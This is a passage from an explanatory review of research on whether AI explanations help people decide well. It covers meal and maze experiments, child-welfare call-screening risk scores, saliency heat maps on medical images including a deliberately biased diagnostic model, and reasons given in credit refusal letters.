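| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate of right answers on these meals, but people with no AI still did far better. Across all the meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the meals where the advice was right. Forcing made people rely less on the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

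Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the study, higher trust and liking went with worse performance when the advice was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that, among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers on these meals from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so their gains differed only on the harder task of also finding the best replacement.

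### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people make a reasonable choice about effort, whereas designers who force people to think assume they would otherwise be lazy or biased. People can accept the advice, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. An explanation will reduce overreliance only if checking takes much less effort than doing the task.

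The team tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced this overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Tracing the highlighted route is only slightly faster than solving a small maze, but it saves a lot of work in a large one.

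Another group received the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). Only the display differed, but people had to map every word onto the maze, and they overrelied as much as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

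These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, under conditions that favour them. The researchers put a visible error in every wrong explanation, whereas real systems often give plausible reasons for wrong answers. The researchers also use their account to reinterpret earlier experiments, suggesting that the reviews in Bansal's study were too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the arguments about law-school questions were too hard to follow. That may be right, but nobody had measured the effort involved. Unless researchers measure it beforehand, they can account for almost any explanation's failure by saying that it was too hard to check.

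### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Results in this field remain mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which one made it worse and six with no explicit effect. To account for such results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer.

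A highlighted route lets people check the AI's answer, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A passage from a trusted encyclopedia that states where Einstein was born also lets them check. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough, since the review may go on to call the film terrible. On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A route that proves the AI chose the right exit is useful even if the AI found that exit in some other way.

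Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether people with an explained AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. Those three included both of Bansal's tasks, where people had done just as well without explanations. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

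The rule explains part of the apartment results. Readers can use the formula to check that three bathrooms and 726 square feet come to $1,516,000, but they can't tell from the screen whether anyone would pay that much. As the rule implies, seeing the formula did not improve people's estimates.

The rule predicts that an explanation people cannot use to verify an answer will be useless, so it does not explain why the formula made them worse at catching the large mistake. Fok and Weld's observation that explanations often persuade people to trust an AI, whether or not it is right, does not explain it either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the coefficients did not follow the model more closely, and those who saw eight coefficients followed it less closely. The harm appeared on the odd apartments, and it vanished when people gave their own estimates first or read a warning. Neither step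 made the formula easier to verify, so the cause must involve attention or habit.

In the meal experiment, anyone could spot the AI's mistake by comparing the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph and seeing that, say, the bread was missing. People who saw the list immediately still followed the wrong advice 64% of the time. Being able to check an answer doesn't help people who have no reason to start checking. Whether people can check an explanation seems to be a good test of whether it could help with a decision, but a poor predictor of whether they will use it.

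### Data scientists misread explanations too

Lay people might miss such mistakes simply because they lack training. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested professionals in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, along with one of two popular explanation tools, and planted faults in the data. One tool drew a curve for each feature's effect on the prediction, and the other displayed Shapley scores.

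To create one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants identified it. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Ten recognised a more general problem, that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some favoured releasing a model even after seeing explanations that the researchers had manipulated into nonsense, though experienced participants were less likely to.

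That work had no comparison group without the tools, so it could not show whether the tools had made things worse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who received static explanation charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people settled for the first plausible interpretation the charts suggested. This fits an attention-based explanation of the apartment results and suggests that expertise gives limited protection against this.

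Interactive tools, which let users change inputs and compare cases, did not solve the problem. People still gave less accurate answers, and they reported more effort and lower usability. In exploratory analyses, accurate answers tended to come from participants who were more sceptical, less confident and less pleased with the tool.

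## Explaining risk scores to child-welfare call screeners

When a teacher in the United States suspects that someone is mistreating a pupil, she reports it to the local child-welfare agency. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate the report ("screen in") or only record it ("screen out"). In 2018, agencies nationwide received 4.3 million reports, screened in 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, *Sibyl*, 2021). Screening out a real case can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can cause a family lasting distress.

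Several agencies now give screeners a risk score computed from government records. In Larimer County, Colorado, where Zytek's team worked, the score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the predicted chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model was a LASSO regression, a linear model that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero or near zero. It had 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court cases.

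The team spent a year with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors, who were experts in child protection but not in machine learning. Together they developed Sibyl, a set of screens that explain the score.

### What the screeners lacked

Zytek and colleagues began by watching screeners work without the model. A group discussed each report for five to ten minutes. They spent much of that time weighing what screeners call risk factors, which make abuse more likely, against protective factors, which make it less likely.

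The researchers then gave three groups the scores for real past reports. Screeners tended to ignore a score when it contradicted their own view. One group, asked whether a score had made them reconsider, answered, "No, [we were] surprised it is that low." That group did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately, and worried that people might look only at the number. Another group looked at the family's history again after seeing a high score.

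Part of the confusion came from what the model predicts. A screener wants to know whether a report warrants an investigation now, but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years, which also depends on what caseworkers and judges do in the meantime. A child with a fresh injury and no official history may get a low score, while a minor complaint about a family with a long history may get a high one.

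### Five ways to explain a score

In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model made its predictions and how much each factor mattered. The team mocked up five displays and asked for comments.

| Display | What it showed | Screeners' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How far each factor raised or lowered this child's score | The most interesting; they wanted risk and protective factors side by side |
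| Sandbox | The new score after a user changed some of the factors | Could look like advice on what to change; might help supervisors review decisions |
| Similar Cases | The histories of earlier children with similar records | Could bias the decision |
| Factor Importance | Which factors mattered most to the model in general | Too much to read during a case; useful for training |
| Factor Distributions | How often removal followed each score, and what those children's records looked like | Too much to read during a case; useful for training |

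The team built the Sandbox because screeners had asked what could change about a child to reduce the risk. They could not learn this from the model, because a factor can predict removal without causing it. The screeners pointed out that colleagues might misread the Sandbox as a guide to causes.

### Rewriting the features

The first version of Sibyl listed the model's features as the developers had defined them. The model used a child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no features, such as "child is less than 1 year old", so a screen could show infancy as a major risk but the numeric age as unimportant. The team merged such features into one line and added up their contributions. If infancy raised a score by 5 and the numeric age lowered it by 1, the merged line would show +4. Merging doesn't change the total, because the contributions are Shapley values, which add up to the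 prediction.

Participants also struggled with lines such as "child has siblings: False", so the final version reads "child does not have siblings". It uses "factors", the word screeners already used, instead of "features", and shows only ten of them unless the user asks for more. The team avoided "positive" and "negative" because a contribution that machine-learning researchers call positive is bad for a child. Factors that raise the score are labeled as risk factors and shown with red bars, and those that lower it are labeled as protective factors and shown with blue bars.

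Better wording could not help when a feature meant nothing to a social worker. One participant saw a large blue bar marking two parents' missing dates of birth as protective, and could not imagine why they would be. Perhaps parents with incomplete records have had little contact with the agency, but there was no explanation on the screen.

The new labels may even encourage this kind of misreading. To a social worker, a protective factor is something that keeps a child safe, such as a trusted adult, but Sibyl applies the term to anything that lowers the score. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, a child's two earlier reports lower the score because the average reported child has more. A screener who sees two earlier reports under "protective factors" could reasonably think the software is broken.

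Zytek and colleagues concluded that, for users like call screeners, understandable features may matter more than a simple model, although researchers often describe regressions as easy to interpret because the models are simple.

### Which display people preferred

The team tested Sibyl first on 12 data and social scientists and then on 13 screeners. Participants read descriptions of reports, saw the score and the displays, and decided whether to investigate. The displays no longer included Similar Cases.

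Screeners called Case-Specific Details helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case reviews, compared with 20.5% for Factor Distributions and 16.4% for the Sandbox. Nobody listed Factor Importance as helpful. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had little time for a second display, and that general facts about the model did not help with the case they were reviewing. Case-Specific Details also resembles the lists screeners already made.

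This preference does not show that the display improved decisions. The researchers did not measure decision quality, and because they had paired real descriptions with artificial records, there were no outcomes to compare the decisions with. The comments on trust aren't very reassuring either, because the most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their own view. That does not help them decide what to do when the two differ. The project clearly improved how the software selected and displayed reasons, but it did not establish whether those reasons would help screeners make better decisions.

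### How workers treated unexplained scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in 2016. Workers who opened it saw a red, yellow and green thermometer, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

The number beside such a display can be hard to interpret. The first version of the tool gave every child in a report two scores, one for removal from home and one for another report to the hotline. Screeners saw only the highest score. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2019) gives an example in which an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15 but not which child or outcome it refers to. The county later stopped predicting further reports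 because high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

A software fault later allowed researchers to study how workers handled wrong scores. Some database queries had returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers screened in about 45% of reports in both periods, but among reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. Part of this rise may come from a rule requiring a supervisor's approval to screen out reports the tool had flagged as this risky.

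Workers used their own judgment as well as the scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful at catching overestimates. They screened in 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, not far below the 66% for all flagged reports.

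De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. The tool displayed none of its inputs, so an explanation might have helped workers find the fault. But they might have trusted a list of inputs and stopped opening the records. A short list of factors like Sibyl's carries the same risk, and a retrospective study of a tool without explanations cannot show which effect would be larger.

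New staff may be less able to catch such errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than did those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. In the Sibyl test, the data and social scientists likewise reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, while screeners did so in 15.6%.

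Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors. Workers judged the score against details of the allegation that the model lacked, and they knew that the outcome it predicted differed from their own aims. Some felt pressure to follow the score. Workers did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, so some reran it with slightly different data to find out, as Allegheny County DHS recounts in its 2024 review. They had in effect improvised their own Sandbox, a display that may be more useful for learning how a model behaves than for deciding a case.

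The county still uses the tool, but for many reports screeners now see a label instead of a numerical score. As of 2024, if the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The county planned to improve training, provide feedback on overrides, and perhaps introduce separate scores for different outcomes.

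In 2024, Allegheny County DHS said its model predicted a child's court-ordered removal from home within two years. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the prediction as the likelihood of "experiencing harm" within two years. The new wording is easier to understand, but if the model still predicts removal, it hides the difference between removal and the harm screeners care about.

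### When the screener and the score disagree

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Some groups, chosen at random, could see a score from a model much like Larimer's, but only after discussing the report.

The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed, and no significant association between scores and decisions. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate association, but the conversations also suggest that the scores had little influence. Workers welcomed, and never questioned, scores that agreed with their own judgment. They found mid-range scores useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

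Beside the risk score, the screen showed the predicted percentage of children whom the authorities would remove from home. This figure was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached only 35% for a score of 20. The workers never discussed these percentages, so the interface failed to turn the prediction into action because they did not take in what it showed.

When a score surprised them, workers usually looked for a flaw in the model. They correctly noted, for example, that the model had no information about the current report and so could not account for a new injury. But they also made mistakes, such as assuming that parents' criminal records had raised the score, when this model did not use them. A list of factors like Sibyl's could have corrected that mistake. It would also have confirmed that the model had no information about the injury, which is a good reason to disregard a low score.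 Such an explanation could therefore succeed without making screeners follow the score more often.

Risk scores may be useful even without explanations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of social workers, reports that combining an algorithm with human oversight improved both efficiency and equity. However, the experiment tested a risk tool, so it cannot show what an explanation would add.

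### Fraud analysts and peer reviewers

Two projects outside child welfare measured whether explanations improved decisions. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe their group's work with Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud. Professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Some analysts saw only the model's score, and others also saw an explanation from one of three popular attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter). None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

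The other project concerned academic conferences, where senior reviewers match each submitted paper with a suitable expert. Software proposes candidates, and the senior reviewer picks one, usually in a hurry. The researchers tested explanations on a simplified version of this task, in which participants matched a summary to the right document. Highlights from general-purpose explanation methods made participants' choices significantly worse, although most participants believed the highlights had helped.

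In one example, rising river levels were the detail that distinguished the right article from the other candidates, but the general-purpose methods failed to highlight it clearly. Chen and Talwalkar's group therefore built a different tool, which highlights similar sentences and phrases in the two texts. It shows people the evidence they need for the choice, without explaining the model. People did better with it than with the model's score alone or the general-purpose highlights. The group has so far reported this result only for the simplified task, and planned to test the tool in more realistic peer-review settings.

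## Heat maps on medical images

Researchers most often explain a model's output on a medical scan with a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image. Its colours mark the parts of the image that most affected the output. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 publications on radiological images of cancer. In 305 of them, researchers explained the model after building it, and 163 of those used visual methods such as saliency maps.

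### How software computes the colours

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which measures how much the model's score S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel brightnesses, and E contains one value for each pixel. Imagine an X-ray with only three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a model that computes a score for pneumonia:

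S = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

The gradient is (4, 1, −2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4. A map that shows only the size of each value colours the first pixel most strongly and the third next most strongly, but doesn't show that brightening the third pixel would lower the pneumonia score.

Suppose the three pixels of one patient's X-ray have brightnesses of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which give a score of 0.4. The first pixel is black and added nothing to that score, but it gets the strongest colour because the gradient measures how much a small change in a pixel would change the score, not how much the pixel contributed. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the brightness, which gives 0, 0.8 and −0.4.

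Grad-CAM, the method that researchers have tested most often with clinicians, colours larger areas. It uses the feature maps in a late layer of the network, which are coarse grids recording how strongly each part of the image shows some learned pattern. For each feature map Aᵏ, the software averages the gradient of the score over all the cells to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

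map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The upper right of the X-ray shows only the first pattern, at strength 2, so its value is 1.0 and it turns red. The upper left shows only the second pattern, at strength 3. Its value is −0.6, which becomes zero, so the doctor sees no colour there even though that area lowered the score.

A red area shows a doctor where something in the image raised the model's score, but not what it was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who looks there and finds a suspicious feature will assume that the model used it. The model may instead have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

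### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps reflect the model at all. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output. Once all the weights were random, the network could no longer recognise objects, so a map that explained the original network should have changed a great deal.

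Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps differed between the trained network and the random one, although the Grad-CAM maps stayed fairly close to the originals on one measure of visual similarity. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they gave almost the same map for both networks. Guided Backpropagation drops negative gradients while working back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

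For methods that multiply the gradient by the brightness, the signs of the scores became random almost immediately, but a map without signs still showed the outline of a bird in the photograph. This happens because multiplying by the brightness carries the picture's light and dark areas into the map. In the three-pixel X-ray, for example, the first pixel is black, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are.

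In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The researchers give the example of CT scans. If a map looks the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model.

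Researchers have since applied these tests to systems that locate objects in images (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023), and developers use them to check new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably when the model's weights were randomized. Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model, so the map may still be inaccurate or useless to a doctor.

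The methods that failed are also uncommon in clinical research. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Those studies used Grad-CAM 20 times and Guided Backpropagation twice. If heat maps fail to help doctors, the failed methods usually can't be the reason.

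### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians notice when a model is reasoning badly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states.

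According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each participant worked through nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They had no advice for the first two cases, AI advice for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with the AI's advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

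Some of the advice came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the team had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the advice moved them from that baseline, in percentage points.

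| | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing a disease that the patient did not have.

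Taken at face value, the figures in the table also mean that advice without heat maps does more harm than good if the model behaves like the biased ones in over a fifth of cases. With heat maps, the threshold is about a third. But the experiment did not establish that the maps reduced the harm from biased advice, so the higher threshold may be due to chance.

This failure came after the maps had been produced, when clinicians had to interpret and act on them. The maps correctly showed what the biased models were using, and the team had chosen examples that it considered obvious, with all the colour on areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both what an explanation is and what it means. In this case, they had to see colour on the bones, realise that the model was judging the patient's age, and conclude that its advice about the lungs was worthless.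 The experiment cannot show which step they failed at, and some may have noticed the odd colours but trusted the advice anyway.

The participants completed a web survey, with no real patients at risk, and were younger than average for their profession. They made treatment decisions in their work but did not specialise in reading images, so clinicians who do might have understood the maps better.

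### Specialists and real wards

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added figures made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to such explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Heat maps also seem to add little when a model is good. In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with advice and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was too small to distinguish from chance, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing the maps were for the worse. When 45 emergency physicians had AI advice with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work on suspected COVID-19 cases, they did not change their diagnoses.

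By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped radiologists check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions more accurately. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy cases, was 79.1% for radiologists with an unexplained AI and 83.8% for those with an explained AI. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, the type of error that the biased models caused in Jabbour's experiment.

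*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment that tested marks showing where the AI identified a problem. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment could not detect overreliance.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's words

Chanda and colleagues tried to make a model's diagnoses easier to interpret by naming what the model had found. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of moles and melanomas with the features they look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The team trained a model to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma when it found at least two of the warning signs. The screen listed the features in words and showed Grad-CAM outlines of where the model had detected each one, in effect giving the doctor a labelled heat map.

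In all, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. The results for accuracy, confidence and trust were quite different:

- Balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis, but the further rise to 73.2% with the explanation could be chance (p = 0.34).
- Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% when the explanation was added.
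- Their trust in the AI's decisions rose by about 18%.

Doctors may not benefit from becoming more confident if they don't also become more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase could also be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 11, so a substantial increase in overreliance is still possible.

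In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013), which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists and fell for 20.

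The researchers suggest several reasons why the second study succeeded. The model was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the explanation the model was most certain of, instead of all of them. Selecting one explanation fits the preference for one or two causes that Miller found in everyday explanations. However, every participant saw the same images first without explanations and then with them. The researchers doubt that doctors remember individual images well enough for this to matter, but seeing each image a second time could account for some of the gain.

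The eye-tracking data also show little sign that explanations led dermatologists to check bad advice more closely. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it gave an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the number of points did not differ significantly between the two phases.

Accuracy can also change while confidence stays the same. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the relevant area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those with typical examples. When it was wrong, about a quarter of the diagnoses in each group were correct. Physicians with boxes accepted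 advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, but the type of explanation had no clear effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the advice. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type was better than none.

Across the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the results look better for opinions than for safety:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
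|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions is less encouraging than it looks. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias. Some of the positive studies measured the combined benefit of AI advice and explanation. The neurosurgeons' study, for example, is counted as a success even though the heat maps added almost nothing to the advice.

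Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on clinical concepts or on examples more promising than heat maps. In one study of prostate scans, radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In another, concept-based explanations improved radiologists' scoring of lesions, but the study had only seven participants. The largest study supporting examples had 118 participants, but they were not experts, and in the chest X-ray experiment, typical examples were less useful than boxes.

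### Should testing replace explanation?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that hospitals do not need an explanation for every case. As Chanda and colleagues summarise the argument, developers can address doubts about a model's reliability by testing it thoroughly on their own data and on data from elsewhere, which avoids the problems that explanations introduce. Doctors routinely use tests and treatments based on this kind of evidence.

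Jabbour's results support this view. Comparing a model's results for older and younger patients would quickly expose one that diagnoses pneumonia from age, without relying on a busy clinician to notice the colour of a collarbone on a heat map. Jabbour also called for careful validation to find biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters but think it is not enough. The clinician is responsible for the diagnosis, and she cannot tell from a good average result whether the model is right about the patient in front of her. If she knows the model based its diagnosis on grey patterns, she can look for them and overrule it if they are not there. European law also gives her some claim to an explanation. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires such systems to be transparent enough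 for users to interpret the output.

This reply assumes that reasons help clinicians overrule a model when it is wrong, rather than just making them more likely to agree with it. Most of the evidence on heat maps is against this. The question is still open for explanations in clinical terms, because the melanoma studies did not show that doctors rejected more of the bad advice. The two positive safety results in Ud Din's review came from unusual designs. One gave clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both required clinicians to compare alternatives, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

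*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a more recent study of cancer staging from 2026, suggests that different explanations expose different errors. Radiologists could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when this exposed a mistake. But they could not use it to check how the AI got from the lesions to the stage of the cancer. An explanation that followed clinical reasoning more closely won the most trust but required more mental effort.

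Developers often do too little validation. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. It found prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data, for only 33 of 717 radiology devices. Researchers do not test explanations much more thoroughly. They validated their explanations in 193 of the 371 cancer-imaging publications, usually by asking experts or users, and relied on quantitative measures in only 10 of those.

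The two approaches can also work together. A developer who has time to test a model with thousands of heat maps is much more likely than a doctor with one to notice that the maps keep highlighting bones. Instead of heat maps, the hospital could then give clinicians a simple instruction not to rely on the model for patients over 80, much as the red warning in the apartment experiment showed people which layouts to watch for.

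No study has yet compared how these options affect patients' health. Ud Din and colleagues write that the field has no randomized controlled trials. This overlooks Jabbour's experiment, but that experiment used written cases, so it could not measure effects on patients' health. None of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to overrule the model.

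## Reasons given to people refused credit

Unlike doctors and social workers, who can overrule a model before anyone acts on its output, a person refused a loan usually learns about the model only after the lender has acted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that an explanation could still help her understand the refusal, find grounds to contest it, or learn what to change to get a different result next time. The grounds may be as simple as a mistake in her records, such as somebody else's unpaid bill.

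To find a mistake, an applicant refused credit needs to know what the lender held against her, while to qualify next time she needs to know what she can do about it. An explanation that helps with one of these aims can be useless for the other.

### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down. Under Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), those reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

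Lenders that use a scoring model need a way to turn a total score into a few reasons. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants, and the commentary accepts other methods that give similar results.

The choice of average can change the answer. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has been in her job for two years gets 40 points.

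| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 51 | 57 |

Compared with the average for people who just passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 6 short on length of employment, so employment is the main reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, she is 12 short on income and 5 short on employment, so the main reason is income, and both answers are accurate. A real model may have dozens of factors, and a lender that reports only a few of them could send her very different letters depending on which average it uses. For a points system like this one, if the factors vary independently, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as a Shapley-based feature attribution, with the signs reversed.

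The regulation sets no limit on the number of reasons, but according to its commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) gives four sample reasons why an applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", and each leaves an obvious question unanswered.

| Reason on the sample form | What the applicant still doesn't know |
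|---|---|
| Insufficient bank references | How many would be enough |
| Type of occupation | Which occupations score better |
| Insufficient credit experience | How to get experience if lenders refuse her |
| Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report | How many are too many, and for how long they count |

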